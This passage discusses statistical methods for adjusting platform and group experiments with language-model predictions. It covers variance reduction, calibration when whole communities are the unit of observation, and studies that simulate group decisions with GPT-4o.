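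Arbour and colleagues also analysed 5,000 users from a large platform's test of a new search ranking. The outcome was conversions, meaning actions the platform wants users to take, such as purchases. Adjusting for a language model's prediction, based on each user's earlier activity, lowered the variance by 1.3%. Adjusting for the user's earlier conversions lowered it by 15.5%, and adjusting for both lowered it by 16.4%. Platforms usually have records of users' past behaviour, so a language model's prediction will often add little. It should help more where the useful information is in text that ordinary statistical methods cannot easily use.

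Medical researchers already adjust for predictions in this way. According to *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025), the European Medicines Agency has qualified the method for Phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, provided that researchers train the model on data from outside the trial and specify it before they see who received the treatment. A platform experiment needs a similar rule, because a researcher who tries many prompts and keeps the one that gives the effect they like best can bias the estimate even when the regression is sound.

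### When one observation is a whole community

The formulas above treat people as independent, which is wrong on a platform where users influence one another. If a company gives a new feed to eight whole communities and keeps the old one in eight others, it has only eight independent observations per condition, even if the communities have a million members.

Broska and Howes extend the calibrated estimator to data of this kind. Their version allows any amount of dependence within a group, as long as the groups are independent of one another. They tested it on television news data in which software had identified the politicians on screen and people had checked some of the results. The ordinary method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time, while the new method's intervals could reach 95%. However, the mathematics assumes many groups, so the method cannot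 make up for a shortage of communities.

With few communities, calibration can even do harm, because the researcher has to estimate the weight from very few points. For normally distributed outcomes and a very large simulated sample, a standard result puts the variance at

(1 − r²) × (n − 2)/(n − 3)

times that of the human data alone, where n is the number of communities per condition and r is now the correlation across communities. With eight communities, the second factor is 1.2, so calibration helps only if r is above 0.41. If r is 0.2, the variance rises by 15%. With 50 communities, any correlation above about 0.14 helps.

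The correlation across communities could be much higher than the correlation across people, because differences between individuals average out. Suppose communities of 5,000 users differ in their average number of hostile replies with a standard deviation of 0.3, while users within a community differ with a standard deviation of 3. A simulator that predicted every community's expected level perfectly, but could not predict differences between users within a community, would have a correlation of 0.10 across users and 0.99 across communities. Real simulators will do worse, since an early quarrel that no simulator could predict can affect how hostile a whole community becomes. A community's hostility in the previous month might predict the outcome as well as a simulator does.

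Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tried calibration on whole groups. They rebuilt three foreign-policy experiments in which people decided alone, among equals, or as advisers to a leader, with GPT-4o playing every participant. In the human data, 3,213 people formed only 771 groups, 406 of equals and 365 with a leader. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six group comparisons, which supports using such simulations to choose what to test.

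The evidence that calibration helped is weaker. It moved the simulated group effects closer to the human ones, but using only the human data would do that too, and Zhu and colleagues compare the two approaches only for people who decided alone. In that comparison, with a quarter of the human data, the average error was 0.085 when the weight on the model's predictions was tuned, 0.086 without the model, and 0.100 with full weight on the predictions. The tuned weight was typically about 0.11. When the human sample over-represented certain kinds of people, full-weight calibration reduced the error in 41% of trials but increased it on average.

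The group simulations were also poorly suited to calibration. Zhu and colleagues drew the personas independently of the groups' membership lists, so a simulated group did not portray the members of its human counterpart. Its decision was therefore little help in predicting whether that human group was more hawkish than others in the same condition. A better test would give each simulated group the profiles of the matching human group's members.

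Small numbers of groups also make it hard to check a simulator. Shao and colleagues examined an experiment on group discussion in which the human effect was 2.9 facts, with a standard error of about 0.8. However many times researchers ran an independent simulation, the smallest margin within which they could show agreement was 1.33 facts, almost half the effect.

Data from people can also be missing for effects on a whole platform. Facebook's voting experiment, for example, provides no estimate from people of the effect of showing everyone the message, so researchers cannot use it to calibrate that effect in Shirani and Bayati's simulation. Researchers also cannot correct a simulated response to a treatment using data from the control condition alone, such as the data Hut and Masoero used to calibrate click rates.

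Companies can reduce the shortage by treating many small, separate communities instead of a few large ones, and by spreading their measurements across them. Suppose a company can survey 1,000 users, and the correlation between members of the same community is 0.05. Surveying 100 users in each of 10 communities gives about as much information as surveying 168 independent users. Surveying 10 users in each of 100 communities raises that to about 690. Broska and Howes designed their estimator for groups like these, where some members are surveyed and predictions are available for the rest. Each community would need its own simulation run, because simulated communities that influenced one another would no longer be independent.
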